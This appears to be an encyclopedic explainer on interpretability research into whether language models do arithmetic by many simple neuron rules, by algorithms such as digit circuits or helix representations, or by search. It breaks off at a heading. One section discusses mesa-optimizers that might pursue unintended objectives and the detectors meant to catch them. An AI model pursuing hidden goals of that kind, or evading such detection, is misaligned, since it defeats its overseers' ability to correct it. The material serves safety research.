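# Heuristic ensembles and forward planning in language models, and their use as negative controls

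## Heuristics, algorithms and search, and how researchers look for them inside a network

A bag of heuristics is a collection of simple rules that a neural network applies in parallel, each covering part of a task and adding a little to the final answer. In forward planning, a language model represents a later word at an earlier point in the text, and this representation affects what it writes. Researchers have reported both in transformers, the networks behind current language models, and sometimes in the same model. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

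A network that gives right answers may be applying many partial rules, running one general procedure, or searching among candidates for the one that scores best. Its outputs rarely show which, because all three can give the same answers on every input anyone has tried.

### Three ways to add 47 and 38

A heuristic is a simple rule that covers part of a task. For addition, one rule might favour answers from 70 to 88 when the first number is in the forties and the second is in the thirties. Another might favour answers ending in 5 when the last digits are 7 and 8. For 47 + 38, these two rules leave 75 and 85. A third rule, which favours 80 to 88 when the numbers lie in 45–49 and 35–39, then selects 85. None of these rules calculates the sum. For 44 + 38, the corresponding last-digit rule favours answers ending in 2, but the third rule does not apply, so 72 and 82 tie. A bag of heuristics is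 therefore reliable only for inputs where enough of its rules overlap.

An algorithm is an organised procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its range. To add 47 and 38, the school method adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The same steps handle 44 + 38 and, with more columns, numbers of any length. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such algorithms with memorization, where a network stores each problem with its answer. Heuristics fall between the two, since each rule covers many problems but not all.

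Search means generating or representing several candidates, scoring them against an objective and selecting by score. For example, one can add 38 and 47 by subtracting 38 from each number from 70 to 88 and selecting the number whose result is closest to 47. The candidates 84 and 86 each miss by one, while 85 gives exactly 47 and is selected. This is inefficient, but it requires only a way to check an answer. A programmer would rightly call this an algorithm too, but adding by carrying involves neither a set of candidates nor an objective.

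Search and a bag of heuristics are easier to confuse, because both can produce a list of scored candidates. In a bag of heuristics, 85 scores highest because several fixed rules happen to favour it, and no step works out how well 85 meets a goal. The difference matters particularly for language models, because they all end their computation by scoring every possible next word or word fragment. If that alone counted as search, all language models would be searching all the time, and the term would not distinguish one computation from another.

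### Optimizers and the tests for them

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training fits this definition because it searches for network parameters that do well on a training objective. When the resulting network is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

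The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so good results alone do not satisfy it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not optimize for anything itself, even though its designer searched for a design that would work.

They also offer a rough model of when training would favour search over heuristics. Suppose that a task has *N* different instances, each needing its own policy, and that training can apply *P* bits of optimization in total. Producing a network that does *x* bits of optimization each time it runs costs *f*(*x*) of those bits. Training spreads the remainder over all the instances, while the network's own search goes entirely to the instance at hand, so each instance receives

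(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

A network without search would get *P*/*N*, assuming that training it to do no search uses up none of *P*. Search therefore helps once *N* exceeds *f*(*x*)/*x*. If ten bits of search require a thousand bits of training, the threshold is a hundred instances. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it matches their expectation that varied tasks such as chess favour search, while tic-tac-toe, which simple rules solve perfectly, does not. They expected many models of 2019, which used far more computation in training than in each run, to be "a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

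An optimizer detector is any test of a network's internals or behaviour for whether it contains an optimizer. People want such tests because a network might search for something that its makers never intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward there, so only a maze with blue doors separates the two objectives. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the worry to next-word prediction, on the ground that a mesa-optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model. But a detector can raise false alarms. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match an arbitrary network, even one with random weights, to any causal model a researcher proposes. A detector built on such a mapping could report search in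 any network. Researchers therefore need negative controls, which are cases known to lack the thing tested for, to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. A network with random weights is simple to make, but it is an easy test for a detector because it can't perform any task. A natural negative control is an ordinarily trained network that performs a task well and that, on the evidence of its mechanism, does so without search. Such networks are harder to find, and choosing a set of them is a separate problem.

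### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens (words, word fragments, numbers or punctuation marks) and outputs one new token at a time. In Llama 3 8B, a language model with openly available weights, each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long.

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

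*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ),

where *h*′ₗ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has added its output. Applying the equation layer after layer shows that the final vector is the starting vector for the token plus everything that all the layers have written. A last matrix turns this sum into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed to the logit of the right answer. The arrangement also suits a bag of heuristics rather well, because small pushes towards the same answer simply add up. It does not rule out an algorithm, whose later steps can read from the stream what earlier steps wrote there.

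Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, and copies information from them in proportion. The other half of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within a single position. Each MLP neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and writes back a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. Nikankin and colleagues treat the pattern as a key and the fixed vector as a value, which makes a neuron something like an if-then rule.

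Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. Interpretability researchers therefore often work with features, which Barez and colleagues define as structures in a model's activations, such as directions, that correspond to a concept and affect behaviour related to it.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one at each layer and position of Llama 3 8B to pick the correct answer to an arithmetic prompt from a thousand possibilities. The probes reached high accuracy only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards.

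A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. They also warn that a probe's low accuracy does not prove that the information is missing.

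To find out whether the model uses what a probe has read, researchers can remove it. If the probe reads a property along a direction *w*, they replace the activation *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which leaves nothing along that direction, and check whether the model's performance falls. A fall suggests that the information mattered, provided that the removal did not damage something else along with it. No fall leaves the matter open, since the model may carry a second copy elsewhere.

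Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with those from another. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", swapped in the stored activation of a single attention head or MLP layer, and measured how far the probability moved from 158 towards 38. A large shift means that the component causally affects the answer at that position, but it does not show what the component computes. A small shift can be misleading, because another component may supply the same information.

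Ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to its average, to see what the model loses. Using an average over many arithmetic prompts erases mainly what distinguishes one sum from another, while using zero also erases what those prompts have in common, including the fact that a number should come next.

Ablation also gives a way to grade a whole circuit, that is, a subset of components that researchers believe carries out a task. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces when the researchers ablate everything else. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

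*F*(*c*) = (NL(*c*) − NL(∅)) / (NL(*M*) − NL(∅)).

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit of any token. NL(*c*) is its value when only the circuit *c* keeps its real activations and every other component is set to its average activation. NL(*M*) is the value for the intact model, and NL(∅) is the value when every component is set to its average. A circuit that does no better than setting every component to its average scores 0, and one that matches the intact model scores 1. Their arithmetic circuit for Llama 3 8B scored 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, on prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

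That figure is high, since Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, but such figures depend on how they are measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested a well-known circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Ablating the connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating the components themselves, and some variants of the method gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The paper concludes that the original researchers might have found a different circuit, and inferred a different algorithm from it, if they had used a different variant.

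Even a faithfulness score that held up under every variant would not show whether a circuit implements an algorithm or a set of heuristics. A circuit that carried digits and a circuit made of range rules and last-digit rules could both reach 0.96. Faithfulness measures how much of the relevant computation the circuit includes, and researchers still have to study the circuit's parts to learn what kind of computation it is.

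### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features influenced which others, and which influenced the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that several studies of language models now use. Because neurons are hard to interpret, they first built a replacement model, in which more readable units replace the MLP neurons. These units are the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the original model's MLP outputs with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

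The copy is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. These prompts were hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was still about 22%.

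To study a particular prompt, they correct the copy by adding error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and by fixing the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. On that prompt, the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original. Fixing the patterns also makes the influences between features additive. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the strength of each edge is the activation of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, which typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and group similar features by hand.

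One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a separate path through features that promote the word's initial in its position in the acronym. The paths meet at features that promote "DAG".

A graph remains a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model, because a copy can match the model's output exactly while using a different mechanism. Researchers usually test a graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the upstream feature's influence in the graph and the effect of removing it. They also found that whole patterns of disturbance in the copy and the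 original agreed fairly well one layer after the intervention, but less well over further layers.

The method has gaps that could hide search. It holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits how the model located it. If a network compared candidates while computing where to attend, the graph would miss the comparison. Graphs also show only active features by default, so a candidate that other features had suppressed to zero would not appear.

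Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and obtained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and they describe them as existence proofs and a biased sample. Even in these examples, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Groups outside Anthropic have also taken up the method. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

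Selected successes can still establish that a mechanism exists. If a graph predicts a path and an intervention on the original model confirms it, the path operated on that prompt, even if the method failed on others. A claim that a network does not search needs more evidence, because it has to cover the parts of the computation that researchers could not read. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say of safety audits that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it is not dangerous, because there is a significant chance that their methods missed the computation that mattered.

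## Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B: many neurons, each with a simple rule

In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that behave much like the range and last-digit rules in the example of 47 + 38. They concluded that the model does arithmetic by adding up the effects of many such rules, not by following a robust algorithm or looking up memorized answers. Their experiments support the claim about rules well. The absence of an algorithm is harder to show, and later studies of Llama models have found more organisation among these neurons than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests.

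### From the prompt to the final position

Besides Llama 3 8B, they studied the larger Llama 3 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the four received extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt contained two whole numbers from 0 to 300, with one of the four basic operators between them and an equals sign at the end. Division meant integer division, so 45 ÷ 4 was 11. They left out prompts whose answer would not fit in one token, such as those with negative results. On the remaining prompts, Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications.

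To find the circuit, they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, as in the swap from 21 + 17 into 226 − 68. If *r* is the right answer to the original prompt (here 158) and *r*′ the right answer to the other (here 38), they scored the effect of a patch as

*E* = ½ [ (*P*\*(*r*′) − *P*(*r*′)) / *P*(*r*′) + (*P*(*r*) − *P*\*(*r*)) / *P*\*(*r*) ],

where *P* is a probability before the patch and *P*\* the same probability after it. A patch that doubled the probability of 38 and halved that of 158 would score 1. They averaged the scores over 100 correctly answered prompts per operator and tested the resulting circuit on another 100.

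Most MLP layers mattered, but very few attention heads did. Three heads serve all four operators, and they copy the first number, the operator and the second number, respectively, to the final position. With three further heads for each operator, the circuits for addition, subtraction and division reached a faithfulness of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked earlier heads from moving information into the positions that the three general heads read, the circuit performed as well as before. So the three heads copy 226, the minus sign and 68 separately, and the model combines them only at the final position.

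The copies contain more than the numbers themselves, because the first MLP layer has already added information about each one. One neuron in that layer fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The three general heads finish copying by layer 16. The probes could decode the answer at the final position from the same layer onward, which suggests that the MLP layers from there on compute it.

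### What individual neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the MLP neurons one at a time, and again very few had a large effect. In each layer from 16 on, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects, about 1.5% of the layer, and set the others to their average values. The circuit still reached high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so they treated each of the four operators as having its own circuit, with 3,200 of these neurons.

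To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers ran the model on every pair of numbers and plotted the neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that fires for a range of results shows up as a diagonal band. To see what a neuron writes, they applied the model's last matrix directly to the neuron's fixed vector, a technique called the logit lens, and listed the number tokens with the highest scores.

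Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires strongly on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171, so other neurons have to separate them. A rule for results that end in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results with a 5 in the tens place would then leave only 158. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 only slightly, and on this account the model gets the right answer because many neurons raise that logit at once.

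From the grids, they drew up five types of rule:

| Type | Condition | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Addition, results from 240 to 270; the neuron's ten highest-scoring numbers are 250 to 259 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction, results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Subtraction, results below 100 that end in 5 |
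| Equal operands | Both numbers are the same | Subtraction; the neuron's highest-scoring number is 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

One neuron can follow several rules. For example, neuron 9988 in layer 30 fires on multiplication prompts when either number is divisible by 13. Its ten highest-scoring numbers, which include 585 and 936, are all multiples of 13. This is mathematically sound because a product is divisible by 13 whenever one of its factors is. Other researchers explain remainder rules by Fourier features, which represent a number by its position on a circle.

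Nikankin and colleagues call a rule direct if it depends on both numbers and its neuron raises plausible answers, as neuron 12439 does. An indirect rule depends on only one number, and its neuron often writes information for later layers instead of answers. For instance, one neuron in layer 16 fires on additions whose first number is at most 50. The numbers it raises most include 922 and 169, which have no evident connection to the sum.

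### Matching neurons to rules

Sorting thousands of neurons by eye was impractical, so the researchers automated the matching. For each rule, the program counts the prompts that meet the rule's condition, then takes the same number of prompts, *k*, on which the neuron is most active. The neuron counts as following the rule if at least 60% of those *k* prompts meet the condition. For a direct rule, the program first multiplies the activation on each prompt by the logit that the neuron's fixed vector gives to the right answer, so that activation counts towards a match only where the neuron supports that answer.

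For example, with numbers from 0 to 300, 4,216 subtraction prompts have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron follows the rule "result from 150 to 180" if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts are among them. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator followed at least one rule. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the grids of the remaining neurons.

The 60% threshold is strict for some rules and loose for others. Results from 150 to 180 make up about 9% of the subtraction prompts, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 9%. But about half of all prompts have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 50%, and a slight preference for even numbers would take it over the threshold. Each neuron can also match any of many conditions, since the remainder rules alone include 83 on each operand and on the result.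 Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what the neurons do, and they set the threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand. Their figure of 91% therefore includes both close and poor fits.

The share of neurons that match a rule also depends on which rules are on the list. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same matching method to the 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B that mattered most for addition. They tested only rules about a single digit of the result, such as a 6 in the ones place, and 66 of the 320 neurons matched one. This does not contradict the 91%, because they left out rules about ranges, remainders and operands. A classifier that they trained on the activations of all 320 neurons together identified the digits of the result with over 90% accuracy, so much of the information about a digit must lie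 in neurons that do not match a rule for that digit.

### Removing and changing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the neurons in the way their labels suggest. For each rule, they set all the neurons that followed it to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that met the rule's condition and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the prompts that met the condition fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on the others.

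Accuracy on a rule's prompts did not collapse when that rule's neurons were removed, so no single rule is essential to its prompts. The paper gives two reasons for this. First, each prompt draws on several unrelated rules. If the neurons for results between 150 and 180 are removed, for example, neurons for results that end in 8 still support the answer 158. Second, some neurons do not fire on every prompt that meets their condition, so removing them makes no difference on the prompts where they do not fire.

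In a second experiment, they tested several rules at once. For each prompt, they worked out which rules its numbers and its right answer satisfied, and set the neurons that best matched those rules to zero. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons that followed other rules, so the labels can predict which neurons a particular prompt needs. However, this result isn't evidence against an algorithm, because an algorithm inside a transformer would also need neurons to write its answer into the residual stream, and removing the neurons that support 158 would break it too.

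Du and colleagues set their 320 neurons to zero, which reduced accuracy on additions from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference. In a more demanding test, they tried to change the model's answer to one they had chosen. They used their classifier to rank the neurons by importance for each digit. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and moved the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7, so that the model would answer 120 + 16 with 137. This worked in 81.4% of cases for the ones digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. Damage alone would rarely produce the chosen digit, so these neurons do carry specific information about digits. But success varied with the pair of digits. Turning a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, and turning it into a 4 only 29.9%. An independent rule for each digit would not explain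 this gap.

### Wrong answers and the course of training

In the illustration with 44 + 38, the bag failed because too few rules applied. Nikankin and colleagues checked whether this explains the errors of Llama 3 8B by comparing 50 prompts that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together contributed slightly less to the logit of the right answer. This may be because neurons fire weakly on some prompts that fit their rule, or because their fixed vectors raise the logits of other numbers in the range more. With such a small difference and only 100 prompts, the comparison can't explain the model's errors with much confidence.

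They also asked whether the rules replace a different mechanism that a model uses earlier in training. They examined public copies of Pythia-6.9B at every 10,000 steps of training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The final set of rule-following neurons built up gradually. At each earlier point, the neurons that would keep their rules to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule-following neurons contributed. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer for each prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every point, so they found no sign of an earlier mechanism.

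However, Pythia-6.9B is a poor proxy for Llama 3 8B. At the end of training, it got only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but that overstates its ability because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The training study shows how a weak model acquired its rules, and a model that learns to subtract reliably may develop differently.

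### Whether the rules exclude an algorithm

A network whose parts each follow a simple rule can still implement an algorithm as a whole. In an electronic adding machine, for example, each logic gate applies a trivial rule to one or two inputs, but the gates are wired to pass carries from column to column, so the machine adds correctly. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends heuristics as a general account of neural networks, but accepts that almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics, given enough of them. It also notes that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, which skews the evidence.

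The claim that there is no algorithm depends on how the rules fit together. Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination as unordered, but their indirect rules suggest some order, since the neurons that follow them write information that later layers use. The direct rules describe when a neuron fires, but not how the model detects that the condition holds. To fire on 226 − 68, for example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs information about the difference, so part of the subtraction must happen in that neuron or before it.

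The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on a model. The same neurons can look more orderly under a different description. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) sorted the MLP neurons of Llama 3 8B by the digit position they were sensitive to. Then, in a prompt such as 347 + 231, which gives 578, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512, which gives 773. If those neurons handle only the units, the answer should become 573. Over 200 pairs of additions, the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

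They suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these digit circuits. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9. They found such a neuron in the hundreds circuit and one for even results in the units circuit. They call this comparison exploratory, and it covered only the most sensitive neurons. The circuits are also very broad. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that sufficed for high faithfulness.

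The school method of addition requires carrying as well as working digit by digit, but all the prompts in the main experiment avoided carries. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the swap transferred the new units digit without its carry. The researchers infer that other components handle carries, but did not identify them. Until someone does, the digit circuits show that the rules are organised by position, but not that they form a complete algorithm.

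Llama 3 8B's mistakes are some evidence that it lacks a general procedure for arithmetic. It gets 3% of additions wrong when both numbers are at most 300, which a working procedure for carrying would not do, although a noisy version might. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave the older model GPT-NeoX-20B prompts with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. It handled two numbers well but got at most 12% of the three-number prompts right. Someone with a general procedure could apply it twice. But in 62% of the prompts, at most one of the three numbers showed up in what the attention layers brought to the final position, so the model may have failed because the numbers did not arrive there. In that case, the failure is little evidence about how the model combines them.

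Tokenization also limits the conclusion. Llama 3 8B reads 226 as one token and has to produce 158 in one step, whereas the school method works on separate digits. Baeumel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, at the point where it is about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer. They found a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that fades after a few layers, and none for the units. They think the tens circuit may check for a carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication builds an explicit representation of the carry if the format puts a space before each digit of the answer, so transformers can learn to carry. The paper suggests that large language models do not learn this because their training data never required it.

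The neurons may form a loose bag or an organised digit-wise procedure, but neither account includes a step that tests a candidate answer, for example by adding 68 to 158 and comparing the sum with 226. The difference between the accounts therefore matters less for the question of search. However, Nikankin and colleagues did not look for such a step, and 9% of their top neurons have no description.

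### The same calculations in symbols, words and code

All of these rules come from bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". If the model used different neurons when the same subtraction appeared in a sentence, the rules would describe how it handles one format rather than how it does arithmetic in general. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. For each format, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked high in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included weaker ones.

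When the researchers kept the shared neurons and set the other late MLP neurons to their average values, Llama 3 8B retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed larger sets of neurons. Removing only the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and earlier MLP layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the late part of the computation.

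Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. The result confirms that the same neurons can write the answer in every format. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures, because the copied activations already contain information about the right answer. The failures probably come from earlier computations that gave these neurons the wrong input.

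The neurons' labels were less stable across formats than their effects. The matching method of Nikankin and colleagues sorted the shared neurons into families such as operand range or result remainder. A neuron can belong to several families, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same ones in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and about 20–25% for the other operators. This agreement is well above what randomly shuffled labels would give, and the sets of families overlapped considerably even when they differed. But if a neuron follows somewhat different rules in symbols and in words, its label only approximately describes what it does.

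Studies with other methods and tasks have found similar neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced circuits neuron by neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found neurons for the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that contribute to addition. With every other MLP neuron in that layer set to zero, the model still got 86% of additions right, compared with 95% when intact. With one exception, the neurons that the model used in the same layer for calculations with months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. Rules tied to the format of a sum would not work for calendar calculations, but rules about numbers might if the model first turns a month into a number. This reuse is therefore consistent with both a bag of general rules and an organised procedure for addition.

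## Addition with periodic number representations in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B

A rule such as "the result ends in 8" depends on where a number falls in a cycle of ten. Fourier features represent that position as a point on a circle, so with period 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 158 share a point. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models add numbers by combining such positions, and they call this an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Either one account is wrong about these networks, or both describe the same computation in different terms.

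### Addition as rotation in small networks

The idea comes from work on modular addition in networks much smaller than a language model. In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number *p*, much as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such sums. The networks first memorized their training examples and only much later answered new ones correctly, a delay researchers call grokking. From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure behind the correct answers. This procedure strengthened gradually during training, and the memorized answers faded only afterwards.

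The procedure treats each number as an angle. For a few frequencies ω, each a whole multiple of 2π/*p*, the network represents *a* by cos(ω*a*) and sin(ω*a*), and *b* in the same way. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out, the middle layers then use the identities

cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*),

sin(ω(*a* + *b*)) = sin(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*).

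The result is the position of *a* + *b* on the circle, as if a clock hand at *a* had turned by *b*. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the output weights then give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer. A single low-frequency cosine gives neighbouring answers almost the same score, so the networks add the scores from several frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies.

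Zhong and colleagues later named this procedure the Clock. They also found that some small transformers use another procedure, the Pizza, and that changing the training settings can change which procedure a network learns. Because even small networks can differ on the same task, finding the Clock in one language model is weak evidence that another uses it.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found periodic components in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition. On the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", components with long periods favoured numbers near 108, and components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 distinguished between those numbers.

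### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They focused on GPT-J because its MLP neurons are simpler than those in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two values computed separately from its input vector.

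They first looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer, using the numbers from 0 to 360. A Fourier transform showed strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. The numbers from 0 to 99 also increased almost linearly along one direction. The researchers therefore modelled the residual stream for a number *a* as *h*(*a*) = *C* *B*(*a*)ᵀ, where *C* is a matrix that they fitted to the model and

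*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10, 100].

With a single period, this describes a helix, which circles while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, the curve goes round four circles at once, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalized helix. It has nine components, though the sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number.

They chose period 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. The pattern with period 2 also disappeared when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 361 instead of 0 to 360, so the Fourier transform alone is weak evidence. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for caution in *Convergent Evolution*. They found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer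 and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe predicted a number's last digit from it no better than chance. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The case for the helix therefore depends on interventions. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum *a*′ + *b*, replaced the activation at the first number with their fitted vector for *a*, and measured how much the logit of *a* + *b* rose. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with other descriptions of the same size, including the first nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The table gives the rise for each description at its best layer.

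| Vector patched in at the first number | Rise in the logit of *a* + *b* |
|---|---|
| Actual activation for *a* | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in *a* | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect when patched in, so the form is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. These tests are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds.

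The helix also did well when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, producing a rise of 7.05 compared with 7.45 for the actual activation. But the principal components did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation *x* − *a* = 0. The model's number representations probably contain structure beyond the helix that matters for these tasks.

### How GPT-J builds and reads the sum

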